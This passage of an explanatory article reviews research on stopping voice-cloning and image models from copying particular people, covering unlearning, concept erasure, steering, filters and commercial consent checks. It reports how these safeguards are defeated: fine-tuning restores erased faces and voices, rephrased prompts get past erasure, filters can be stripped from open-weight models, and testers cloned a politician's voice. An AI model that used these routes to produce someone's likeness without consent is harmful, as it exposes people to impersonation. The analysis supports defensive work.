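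People who have published little so far but plan to publish more, such as someone starting a podcast, are most likely to benefit. If they alter every episode, a stranger searching for their voice online will find only protected recordings.

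## Unlearning experiments on voices

Retraining Voicebox without ten readers' recordings barely weakened their clones, because the model imitates the voice in whatever clip it is given. It holds no separate copy of Penhale's voice that a developer could delete. To stop it from imitating her, the developer has to train it to speak in some other voice when the reference clip is hers. Researchers call this unlearning, though the model has to learn to tell her voice from everyone else's.

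Unlearning can add information about a person to a model. Penhale was never in the training set, so the developer would have to train the model on her voice to make it refuse to copy it. Someone with a clip of her could then discover that she had opted out by noticing that the model copies other people's voices but not hers.

### Teaching a model to answer in a random voice

Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), the method of Kim and colleagues, relies on the random voice that Voicebox produces when it receives only text. The developer copies the finished model and trains only the copy. The original is called the teacher. In each round of training, the teacher generates speech for a sentence without a reference clip. The copy receives the same sentence together with a clip of someone in the forget set, and training pushes its output towards the teacher's. Eventually a clip of that person has roughly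 the same effect as no clip at all.

Most of the training uses recordings of other people. The copy is still trained on the ordinary task of filling a gap in the same voice for those recordings, so that it doesn't learn to ignore every reference.

If θ is the original model, θ⁻ the altered one, x_f a clip of a person in the forget set and y the text, the aim is:

θ⁻(x_f, y) ≈ θ(y)

The substitute voice has to vary, because if the model just raised the pitch of Penhale's voice, someone could lower it and recover the original.

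The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, follows from how Voicebox makes sound. The model starts from random noise and moves towards speech in small steps, predicting at each one which way to go. If x₀ is the noise and x₁ the target speech, the right direction u is approximately x₁ − x₀. With single numbers in place of sound, noise of 1 and a target of 5 give a direction of 4. A prediction v of 3 is off by 1. The loss averages the squared errors over the blanked-out stretch of the recording:

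L = average of ‖u − v‖²

For someone in the forget set, the target x₁ is the teacher's sentence in a random voice. For everyone else, it is the real recording. TGU adds the two losses together:

L_total = λ · L_retain + (1 − λ) · L_forget, with λ = 0.2

The forget set thus gets four times the weight of the retain set, presumably because its clips make up only about a fifth of the training examples.

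### Results on Voicebox

Kim and colleagues tested TGU on the same ten readers they had left out in the retraining experiment. They compared it with three other ways of altering the model:

| Method | Similarity, forget set | Word error rate, forget set | Similarity, other people | Word error rate, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 | 2.5% |
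| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 2.6% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.402 | 5.0% | 0.437 | 6.1% |
| Maximum difference from the original | 0.179 | 47.2% | 0.408 | 5.2% |

TGU almost entirely stopped the model from copying the ten readers and did little harm to clones of other people. Its score of 0.169 is about what two different speakers might get, since the middle half of different-speaker pairs scored between 0.02 and 0.17. The 25 listeners' average rating of how closely the clones matched the forget-set readers fell from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5, while their rating for other people rose from 4.47 to 4.67.

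Gradient reversal, the most obvious approach, failed. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error, so reversing the adjustments for Penhale's recordings should make the model worse at reproducing her voice. But the error can grow without limit, and the method doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so mispronounced words count as success as much as a different voice does. Because Voicebox doesn't keep voice and words in separate parts, the damage spread to both, and to clones of other people.

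The method in the last row trains the model to differ as much as possible from the original on the forget set, while staying close to it on everyone else. It has the same weakness. A speech recogniser got nearly half the words in its output wrong, although its similarity score of 0.179 looks excellent on its own. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce noise. TGU avoids this by training the model to produce a clearly spoken sentence.

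Sample-Guided Unlearning also sets a target, but a less suitable one. It joins a clip of a forget-set reader to a recording of someone else and has the model fill in the second recording. The model then has audio on only one side of the gap, whereas Voicebox normally learns with audio on both sides. This probably explains why the model became worse at copying other people.

The result was similar on a second corpus. With a version of Voicebox trained on LibriTTS, TGU lowered the similarity for ten speakers from 0.503 to 0.184 and for other people from 0.610 to 0.548. The drop for other people was larger than in the main run, which may be because this run had only 10,000 training steps, compared with 145,000.

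Kim and colleagues also proposed a score for how random the substitute voices are, where 1 means fully random. TGU scored 0.871 on the forget set. The original model, which copied the readers' voices faithfully, scored 0.846 on the same set, so a high score is weak evidence of randomness.

Unlearning is less secure if outsiders can train the model further. When the team fine-tuned the altered model on 15 minutes of speech from each of the ten readers, the similarity between its output and their voices rose to 0.735, slightly above the level before unlearning. The model became much worse at copying anyone else, but that wouldn't matter to someone impersonating one person. With one minute per reader, the similarity stayed at 0.162. Kim and colleagues infer that an attacker with a short sample could not succeed, but that is too strong a conclusion from one failed attempt, in which the extra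 training also wrecked the model's general ability to copy voices.

### A much weaker result on another model

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied TGU to F5-TTS, the open-weight model trained on Emilia. They chose ten speakers from the training set as the forget set. Similarity for these speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and for other people it fell almost as much, from 0.678 to 0.549. The training took 430 hours (18 days) on two graphics processors.

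The two studies used different recognition networks, so the similarity scores of 0.510 and 0.169 are not comparable, but the relative changes are informative. On Voicebox, TGU lowered similarity by 76% for the forget set and by 3% for others. On F5-TTS, the reductions were 22% and 19%, so TGU mostly made the model worse at copying everyone's voice.

Sample-Guided Unlearning failed in a different way on F5-TTS. It brought the forget set down to 0.106, but other people fell to 0.290.

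One plausible reason is that Emilia's podcasts and online videos vary far more than audiobooks, which may make it harder for a model to learn to tell one person's voice from another's. Another is that Lee and colleagues ran other people's code on a model it was not written for, and they had a competing method to promote, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would have. Either way, the Voicebox result may not carry over to a different model.

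### Steering the model during use

The competing method, TruS, needs no training. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters its internal calculations as it generates speech, which is steering rather than unlearning in the strict sense.

TruS first runs the model on clips of 30 different people and averages the numbers that appear inside it at each layer and each step of generation. This average represents a voice that belongs to nobody in particular. When a clip of someone on the opt-out list arrives, TruS finds the direction S in which that person's numbers X differ from the average, and subtracts 1.2 times whatever lies along it:

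X_new = X − α(X · S)S, with α = 1.2

Suppose the average is (4, 0) and Penhale's clip gives (4, 3). They differ only in the second number, so S is (0, 1) and X · S is 3. Subtracting all 3 would give the average, (4, 0). With α at 1.2, the result is (4, −0.6), slightly past the average. TruS does this only at the layers and steps where the person differs most from the average, because changing all of them made the words less accurate.

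TruS partly reduced the similarity, from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in the training set and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. For the second group, the word error rate also rose from 2.0% to 3.3%. It is hard to tell whether a clone at 0.477 would still fool Penhale's sister, because Lee and colleagues didn't test with listeners and don't report how real recordings of different people score on their network. In a separate test with emotional speech, steering hardly changed the emotion, but the unsteered clones had a similarity of only 0.217.

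Lee and colleagues write that TGU and Sample-Guided Unlearning "cannot handle unseen individuals", meaning people outside the training set. Kim and colleagues had tested this with one speaker from a different corpus. TGU lowered that speaker's similarity from 0.678 to 0.186 and left other people's similarity at 0.630. One speaker is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because TGU needs only recordings of a person, whether or not the model has trained on them. The more convincing objection to TGU is the resources it requires.

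TruS leaves clones of other people unchanged because it switches on only for people on the list. This assumes the system can always identify the speaker in a clip, and the experiments supplied that identity. A service that can reliably recognise Penhale could instead refuse the request, as a blocklist does, which would leave no resemblance. Steering also protects people only when the model stays on the developer's servers, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

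### What happens with longer lists

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested how well a model can learn not to imitate the voices of 1, 15 or 100 people. They adapted TGU to StyleTTS2 and added a version of their own. In both methods, the model learns to respond to a clip from the forget set by speaking in the voice of a real person from the retain set. Their version takes the target directly from a recording of that person instead of from the teacher's imitation. They also tried adding a penalty for staying close to the voices in the forget set.

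Their main measure is the AUC, here the probability that a random clone of a retained person is closer to its reference than a random clone of a listed person is. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 is perfect. For people who were in StyleTTS2's training set, the results were:

| | 1 person | 15 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Best altered model | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
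| Filter using a recognition network | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Filter that always knows who is listed | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The altered models got much worse as the list grew. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices become crowded, so pushing the model away from one listed person pushes it towards another. Garbled speech also inflates the AUC of 0.95 for a single person, because it does not closely resemble anyone's voice. That model's word error rate on the person's clips rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and its automatic naturalness score fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. Without the extra penalty, the speech stayed clear and the AUC was 0.79.

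The two filters leave the model unchanged and check the reference before it reaches the model. If the reference appears to come from someone on the list, the filter replaces it with a clip of another person. The realistic version compared each reference with every recording of the listed people and treated any similarity above 0.86, the recognition network's default cut-off, as a match. This version was useless because it must have replaced nearly everybody's reference. Even with only one person on the list, the similarity for everyone else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, about the same as for the listed person. A stricter cut-off would presumably have worked better, but the team tested only the default.

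When it perfectly identified who was on the list, the filter beat every altered model at 15 and 100 people and did no harm to people not on it. On this evidence, improving speaker recognition looks more promising than altering the model if a company runs its own service. The comparison doesn't help with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the filter.

The study also tested whether the replacement voice resembles someone else who opted out. With 15 people on the opt-out list, clones from the altered models had an average similarity of 0.91 to the closest other person on the list. With 100 people, the average was between 0.91 and 0.95. Both results are above the 0.86 cut-off, and the team calls this an unsolved problem.

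The measure may explain much of this. The unmodified model scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the same test, and so did the perfect filter, which substitutes people who are not on the list. The recognition network is lenient, so it will rate almost any voice as close to somebody in a group of 15. A stricter network or a panel of listeners would show whether people hear the resemblance.

People in the training set were somewhat harder to suppress. The best AUC for them was 0.95 with one person and 0.77 with 15, compared with 0.99 and 0.81 for people outside it. The single-person comparison means little, because each group had only one person and the unmodified model already scored 0.59 for the outsider. The gap at 15 people is small but more credible, and it fits the other evidence that a speech model copies the people it trained on slightly better than it copies strangers.

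### Requests that arrive one at a time

Most unlearning experiments handle the whole forget set at once, but real requests would arrive over months and years. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also developed TGU, had Voicebox unlearn one reader after another, using only the newest reader's recordings each time.

TGU failed badly at unlearning readers one after another. The first reader's similarity fell from 0.721 to 0.164, as intended, but rose to 0.612 after the model unlearned a second reader. The second reader's similarity also rose, from 0.198 to 0.546, after the model unlearned a third.

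This happens because the half of the training that preserves the model's ability to copy other voices rewards it for copying any voice it hears. The new round doesn't mark the first reader as an exception, so the model regains the ability to copy that reader's voice.

A developer could prevent this by repeating the training with everybody who has ever opted out, but then each request takes longer than the last. On two graphics processors, TGU took 29 hours for one reader and 87.5 hours for the third request, which covered all three readers. The developer would also have to keep everyone's recordings, which is awkward when people have asked for their data to be erased.

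The team's alternative, CORTIS, restricts each round of training so that it doesn't undo earlier ones. It changes only the 30% of parameters that matter most for the new person and comparatively little for anyone else. It also records the directions in which earlier rounds moved the parameters and removes those directions from each new adjustment. If unlearning Penhale had moved two parameters along (1, 0), and the next person's training called for a change of (0.3, 0.5), CORTIS would apply (0, 0.5) instead.

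After five requests, all five readers had similarities below 0.18. The third request took 3.5 hours instead of 29. When the team left out the protection of earlier directions, the first two readers' similarities rose back to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request, so the protection helps keep earlier readers' similarities low.

Unlearning also gradually reduced the model's ability to copy other people's voices. Their similarity score fell from 0.649 to 0.602 after one request and 0.527 after five. Kim, Kang and colleagues treat anything below 0.46 as a failure, because real recordings of one person rarely score lower. Most of the decline came in the first two rounds, so it may level off, but five requests are far too few to tell, and a popular service could receive thousands. The five readers also had quite different voices, which probably made the task easier, and the team did not test whether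 further training could bring the voices back.

### People who sound alike

A model that refuses to copy Penhale's voice should still be able to copy her sister's. Kim and colleagues tested this with clips of retained people that had a similarity above 0.40 to at least one clip in the forget set. TGU lowered the average similarity of these people's clones only slightly, from 0.637 to 0.622. This is encouraging, but two recordings of the same person usually score above 0.46, so the 0.40 cut-off includes many voices that are only loosely similar, and sisters' voices might be much closer than that.

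The opposite error, failing to recognise Penhale herself, is at least as worrying. A model that distinguishes finely between similar voices might make it when she has a cold or is calling from a car. The ten readers' test clips came from the same audiobook corpus as their training clips, so the experiments don't show whether the model would still refuse if the microphone or the speaker's mood changed.

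Researchers disagree about how distinctive voices are. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review decades of research and find no support for the idea that each person has a stable, unique vocal pattern. Recorded speech varies with emotion, age, health and equipment, and speaker embeddings capture some of that variation. *Human Voice is Unique* (2025) uses statistics to argue that no two voices match if one measures enough features finely enough.

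Whether two people have matching voices depends on how finely the voices are measured, so the disagreement matters less for an opt-out list than it seems. When *Human Voice is Unique* sorts each feature into four levels, the chance that people with matching voices exist is about one in ten million. With three levels it is about 5%, and with two it is close to certain. The paper suggests that human hearing is about this coarse, since many voices sound the same to people. A network processing a short, noisy clip probably works at a similar level.

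Longer opt-out lists produce more false matches even if the recognition network stays equally accurate. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. With 100 people on the list, a user who isn't on it has about a 1% chance of matching someone who is. With 10,000 people, the chance is 63%, assuming that the errors are independent. Published error rates may also be too optimistic. According to *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019), standard evaluations compare essentially random pairs of speakers, whereas an opt-out system has to distinguish a user from the closest voice among thousands.

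Voice actors have a strong reason to opt out, and their voices are especially hard to tell apart. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* describes tests on 1,168 Japanese voice actors, each performing in several styles. The best combination of networks misidentified the actor in 2.6% of real recordings. When the recordings came from separate sessions, the error rate was still 13% after statistical corrections.

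Checking a service's output instead of its references was no easier. A recognition network built for English wrongly matched about half of the clones of people outside the roster to an actor on it. At the same cut-off, it missed 32% of one system's clones of actors on the roster. A network trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the false matches to between 1.5% and 10%.

In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky that many people thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses and found that Johansson's was closer to it than 98% of the others were. About a dozen actresses were therefore at least as close. A rule strict enough to block Sky for resembling Johansson might also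 stop some of those actresses from cloning their own voices.

### Keeping the voices of people who opted out

Every method tested here needs a sample of the voice it is supposed to protect. In the Voicebox experiments, TGU used about 15 minutes of speech per person. Penhale has eleven seconds of speech online, so she would have to make a long recording for a company she doesn't want to have her voice. TruS needs only one clip, but it keeps an embedding of each person for as long as the protection lasts, as does any filter that checks references against a list.

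An embedding reveals less than a recording, but it is still biometric data. Penhale could consent to this use and might well think it worthwhile, but someone who opted out because they distrust the company probably wouldn't.

CORTIS comes closest to avoiding the problem, because the developer can delete each person's recordings after training. But CORTIS keeps a map, calculated from those recordings, of which parameters mattered for each earlier person. Whether anyone could learn something about a voice from such a map is an open question. The altered model must also contain enough information to recognise the person, or it couldn't refuse.

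The company also has to check who is asking, because otherwise someone could submit recordings of a rival narrator and stop the model from speaking in that narrator's voice. But asking people to prove their identity means collecting still more personal data.

A removal request binds only the developer who receives it. If Penhale wanted ten companies to stop cloning her voice, she would have to send each of them a recording of it.

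## Unlearning experiments on faces

Unlike Voicebox, an image generator such as Stable Diffusion links a person's name to their face. Researchers can change that link so that typing "Bram Teller" produces someone else. They call this concept erasure because the same methods also remove objects and painting styles.

The best methods can erase 50 famous people from a model at once and leave most other celebrities recognisable. But later fine-tuning, even on pictures of other people, can bring erased faces back. Erasing a name also does not stop a model from copying a photo that a user supplies.

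### How a name loses its face

In the part of Stable Diffusion that draws the picture, cross-attention layers multiply the text encoder's output by matrices of learned parameters, and this is how the words influence the image. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), published in 2024, changes only these matrices. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, write the objective for methods of this kind as:

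minimise Σ ‖W′τ(e) − Wτ(a)‖² + Σ ‖W′τ(p) − Wτ(p)‖²

W is an original matrix, W′ is its replacement, and τ converts a piece of text into numbers. The first sum covers each name e that the developer wants to erase, and moves its result towards that of a neutral phrase a, such as "a person". The second sum covers the names and phrases p that should keep working, and keeps their results about the same. Because this is a least-squares problem, a formula can give the best W′ directly, without gradual training.

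Suppose each piece of text were only two numbers and W were (2, 3). "Bram Teller", at (1, 1), gives 2×1 + 3×1 = 5, and "a person", at (1, 0), gives 2. Changing W to (2, 0) makes Teller's name give 2 as well and leaves "a person" unchanged. But it also changes the result for a co-star's name, at (1, 0.5), from 3.5 to 2. The developer can add the co-star to the second sum, but no W satisfies all three requirements, so the formula gives one that satisfies them only approximately. Real text embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes it possible to satisfy more requirements at once, but this becomes harder as the list of names grows.

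Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, fine-tunes the model instead. Stable Diffusion generates a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise in it and removing some of that noise. ESD trains the model until its predictions for the name being erased resemble those for an empty prompt. MACE, from 2024, combines a formula with fine-tuning.

Researchers usually score an erasure by generating portraits and running them through the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a free program that names the celebrity in a picture. The detector should no longer recognise the erased people but should still recognise everyone else. *SPEED* (2025) describes a common version of the test, which uses 200 celebrities whose generated portraits the detector recognises very reliably. Researchers erase 10, 50 or 100 of them and try to preserve another 100. The results therefore apply to celebrities, and may not hold for someone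 like a local councillor, whom the model can only just draw.

A model that drew no faces at all would pass the first half of this test, so *Set You Straight* (2025), which erases 100 celebrities at once, also reports how often the preserved people are recognized and what share of pictures have a clear face. Researchers also check general image quality by comparing pictures from ordinary prompts before and after the erasure.

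### Damage to other people's faces

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, compared seven methods for erasing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column shows how much the pictures generated from 10,000 prompts by real users differ from the original model's, and lower numbers mean less change.

| Method | Erased people recognised | 100 others recognised | Change in other pictures |
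|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7% | 10% | 9.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 90% | 87% | 8.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 3% | 63.6 |
| Receler | 0% | 86% | 19.0 |
| MACE | 3% | 85% | 11.1 |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88% | 4.2 |
| ItD | 0% | 89% | 0.9 |

The detector recognised 89% of the original model's portraits of the 100 others. ESD and AdvUnlearn therefore erased almost everybody, and Concept Ablation almost nobody. Receler's 86% is hard to believe, because its portraits of the others matched their prompts worse than those of any other method. If the detector scored only pictures in which it found a face, Receler could have reached 86% with a few good portraits even if many others were ruined.

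ItD, the team's own method, adds a small network to the text encoder. The network breaks each name into features and suppresses those found only in the erased names. If a prompt seems to contain none of those names, ItD passes it through unchanged, which explains the low figure in the last column. Like TruS for voices, ItD steers the model rather than making it unlearn.

The recognition figures for the 100 others are probably higher than they would be for other people, because the competing methods were told to preserve those 100 and the training data for ItD's network included their names. In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists and preserved those of 100 others. With MACE, the detector's accuracy on celebrities fell from 89% to 11%, although celebrities were on neither list. The other methods that worked well on celebrities did not have this problem.

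Erasing even ten people from an image model can badly damage its pictures of other subjects. Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities using five methods and had a large vision-language model rate how well each picture resembled its subject, from 0 to 100. With UCE, the erased people scored only 4, but 15 subjects that should have been unaffected scored just 31. With ACE, a newer method, those 15 subjects scored 77, but the erased people scored 29.

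Pham and colleagues attribute part of this trade-off to training with prompts that contain only a name. When a model draws Barack Obama, it often adds a suit and an American flag, and an erasure that changes the whole picture also weakens the model's ability to draw suits and flags. They therefore pair prompts that differ only in the person, so that "Henry Cavill waving" has to match a neutral person waving. With ESD, this lowered the score of the erased people from 12 to 6 and raised that of the other subjects from 32 to 46. With UCE, a related technique improved the erasure slightly but lowered the other subjects' score from 31 to 24.

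Erasing one face is especially likely to damage others because faces have so much in common. The numbers that represent Bruce Lee's name inside the model encode both him and a face in general. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to separate the two with a method called CARE, which compares the target with about six other concepts and mostly removes what the target doesn't share with them. Like ItD, CARE steers the model without changing its parameters.

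The team tested CARE on Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump, one at a time. Erasing Bruce Lee changed pictures of Tom Cruise by 5.9 on the scale used in the table above, compared with 13.1 for the best earlier steering method and 71.2 for MACE. The scale counts any change, including in pose or background, so the MACE score doesn't mean that Cruise became unrecognisable. A separate measure of how well the pictures matched his name fell only from 31.1 to 28.1. The team didn't use face recognition, so it is unclear how much of Lee's likeness remained.

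CARE worked less well when the comparison group was too similar to the target, because it then protected some of the features it was supposed to remove. Erasing Teller without damaging what the model has learned about an actor who looks like him would presumably be difficult for the same reason.

### Whether the face stays away

Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its release. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would undo an erasure. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. None of the new pictures showed an erased person. The detector recognised the erased people this often:

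| Method | After erasure | After fine-tuning on other people |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% |
| SalUn | 36% | 94% |
| ESD | 14% | 95% |
| SDD | 56% | 97% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure for four of the seven methods, even when it wasn't meant to recover the faces. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model to make better portraits of other actors could restore Teller's face without knowing that a developer had removed it.

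Suriyakumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, erasing a person clears certain directions in the image model's parameter space. Fine-tuning on new pictures moves the parameters in other directions, but if these overlap even slightly with the cleared ones, part of what was erased comes back. Portraits of other celebrities probably overlap a good deal with the erased portraits, since both teach the image model to connect a name with a face, so calling them "unrelated" is slightly inaccurate. Fine-tuning on landscapes might do less harm.

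UCE was the exception, and Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that its erasure lasts because it ties the name to a general phrase such as "a person" and changes only the cross-attention layers. This should work well for people, since a name is a specific piece of text, whereas nudity can appear in response to many words. However, UCE was also one of the methods that badly damaged other subjects in the test by Pham and colleagues.

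A harder test is to fine-tune an erased model on pictures of what the developer removed. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this using DreamBooth with ten kinds of object and five painting styles, but no faces. On average, an image classifier recognised the objects in 75% of the original model's pictures. This fell to 11% after erasure with UCE, then rose to 58% after fine-tuning. With ESD, it fell to 0.5%, then rose to 47%. The painting styles also returned after fine-tuning.

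Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure hides a concept without removing it. Their experiment does not quite show this, because personalisation can also add a completely new concept to a model, as the fine-tuning tests by Creţu and colleagues showed. To find out whether the concept remains in an erased model, researchers would need to compare how quickly that model and one trained without the concept learn it. The distinction matters little to someone who wants to stay erased, because a few pictures are enough to make either model produce their face.

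In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to make erasure last longer, but they did not test it on faces either. They erased guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style, then fine-tuned the models on an unrelated subject, usually a dog. On the study's basic measure, guns came back in 24% of tests with ESD, up from 2% before fine-tuning, and in 10% with UCE, up from 8%.

Li and colleagues found that some attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention layers, hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning and tend to return to their original behaviour if an erasure has altered them. Their remedy, SHACE, therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads and makes the erasure elsewhere in the model. With those heads frozen, the share of tests in which guns came back rose from 0% to 6%, compared with a rise from 0% to 34% when no heads were frozen.

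Freezing heads clearly helped, but the choice of heads may matter less than the theory suggests. When the team froze 30 heads at random, or the 30 least stable ones, guns came back in only 4% of tests. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to provoke the erased concept succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads frozen, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, so choosing stable heads seems to have improved the erasure itself more than its durability.

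Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that change a model's parameters, offers no general guarantee that a concept will stay erased if someone fine-tunes the model on it. Of these three studies, only the one by Suriyakumar and colleagues tested real people's faces. Repeating its celebrity test with SHACE and other methods from 2026 would be useful.

### Copying a face from a photo

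UCE's objective contains only text. After someone erases Teller's name, a model that accepts reference photos can still copy his face from a photo, because the request doesn't depend on his name. Erasure by name doesn't help Penhale either.

Adapting the same mathematics to faces does not work well. Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, experimented on Arc2Face, a generator that takes an ArcFace embedding of a person instead of a written description. They tried to make it unlearn 50 people, one at a time, starting from the original model each time. The table shows the average similarity between the generated faces and the people they were supposed to show:

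| Method | Person to be forgotten | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| UCE, adapted to embeddings | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU, the team's own method, trains the model to draw a different person, called the anchor, whenever it receives the embedding of the person to be forgotten. In a smaller test, imitating the anchor alone still left a similarity of 0.56, so PIU also pushes the result away from the original face. For example, if the model's prediction is 2 for the anchor and 5 for the person to be forgotten, the target becomes 2 − (5 − 2) = −1. A second part of the training keeps everyone else's faces as they were.

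The best anchors were people who looked only slightly like the original. A close match left too much of the original face, and a very different one made the pictures worse. The anchors in these tests came from a collection of celebrity photos. A company that copied this approach would replace one real person's face with features of another's, and the second person might object. An invented face would avoid this problem.

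PIU used several photos of each person, but Penhale might want to provide only one. Research on unlearning a person from a single image began with *GUIDE* (2024), which works on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN can reconstruct a photo by finding the internal code that produces the closest match. *LEGATO* (2026) defines the task as changing the generator so that this code yields a different face, while codes for other people still work. It also tests whether the change covers other photos of the same person. *SUGAR* (2025) extends the task to many people, including some from outside the GAN's training data.

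Most current generators are not GANs. *IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) applies the single-photo approach to FastComposer, a generator that takes a reference photo and a written prompt. It retrains only the image encoder, which turns the photo into numbers. To find the numbers that carry a person's identity, it puts someone else's face into the photo and compares the two sets of numbers. If the original gave (5, 2, 9) and the altered version (1, 2, 8), the first number would matter most. IREU shifts the 40% of numbers that change most and tries to leave the rest alone.

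With five people unlearned, the average similarity between their photos and the generated pictures was 0.02, or 0.15 for photos of them that IREU had not trained on. For other people it was 0.53, about the same as with one person unlearned. A simpler version that shifted all the numbers ruined everyone's likeness, and the similarity for other people was only 0.01. The team also showed pictures made before and after the unlearning to 54 participants, who judged the two to be the same person 12.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier method.

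These results are good, but they cover very few people. Unlearning five people took 12 times as many training steps as unlearning one, and the voice experiments suggest that unlearning 100 could be much harder. The retrained encoder also worked in a second generator, PhotoMaker, without further training. A company could therefore easily use it in several products, but users of an open-weight model could also easily remove it. The developer also needs a photo of each person, much as voice unlearning needs a recording.

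### What erasure is still good for

Many people who make a fake picture of a celebrity will just type the name, and erasure stops that. Finding photos, downloading a model and fine-tuning it takes more time and skill, and some people will not bother. Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose results are among the most damaging for concept erasure, still call it a valuable tool for developers.

Unlearning is most useful when the model stays on a company's own servers. Users then cannot alter the parameters or remove an added component, and only the company's own updates can bring a face back. The company can test for this by generating portraits of the erased people after every update, as the researchers did. If the service also accepts reference photos or lets users fine-tune a model, those features need other protections.

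A service could also refuse prompts that contain certain names, which is easier than unlearning and doesn't degrade the model's images of other faces. But a list of names misses alternative spellings and indirect descriptions. Rephrased prompts can also get past an erasure trained only on the bare name, which is one reason Pham and colleagues train on names in varied contexts.

For open-weight models, erasure protects Teller only until someone fine-tunes the model, perhaps for an innocent purpose. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who would then be responsible, the developer whose erasure did not last or the user who undid it by accident. A developer could at least publish the erased names with the model so that users could check their own versions, but some of those named might not want their requests made public.

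## What commercial services do to prevent cloning without consent

A company that runs a cloning model on its own servers can check each request before the model produces anything. It can ask who the user is and whether the speaker agreed, and compare the recording with a list of protected people. It can then inspect and mark the result. In late 2026, some services do most of this and others do very little. OpenAI clones voices only for approved customers and requires a recording of the speaker giving consent. But in July 2026, testers cloned Joe Biden's voice on Speechify, a text-to-speech service, and used the clone to read the message from a 2024 robocall that told people not to vote.

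Requiring proof of consent helps ordinary people most, because it can protect someone who has never heard of the service. An opt-out register stops working once the list gets long.

### Accounts and payment

Speechify asked only for an email address to open an account, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. Speechify's cheapest plan with voice cloning cost $19 a month. Payment leaves a record that investigators can follow, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists collecting card details and verifying customers' identities among the recommended safeguards.

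OpenAI is stricter. Customers who want to clone a voice from a recording have to go through its sales team, and each organisation can create at most 20 such voices.

These checks identify the user but don't show whether the owner of the voice agreed. A former colleague of Penhale's could open an account in his own name, pay with his own card and upload her voicemail greeting. He might hesitate because she could trace him later, but nothing at this stage would stop him.

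### Proof that the speaker agreed

OpenAI's developer guide describes a check that uses two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic version of it. The second is the sample to be cloned, up to 60 seconds long. OpenAI rejects the request if the first recording departs from the script or the voices in the two recordings don't match.

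The colleague would fail this check if he submitted only the greeting, because it doesn't contain the sentence, or if he read the sentence himself, because his voice wouldn't match hers. The system only has to compare two recordings. If its recognition network wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 10,000, it would accept about one in 10,000 impostors who read the sentence in their own voice.

OpenAI used to rely more on contracts. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company described Voice Engine, a model that cloned a voice from 15 seconds of speech, and said it would not release the model widely. The few partners with access had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners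 used it.

One of those partners, a health system, used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. The current check might reject a patient like her.

Other services ask for less:

| Service | Proof that the speaker agreed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cloning from a recording | Set sentence read aloud, matched to the sample |
| Alania-2, professional clones | Live reading, matched to the sample |
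| Alania-2, instant clones | The user's statement |
| Speechify, July 2026 | A script that the service did not check, and a tick box |
| xAI, October 2026 | None mentioned in the developer guide |

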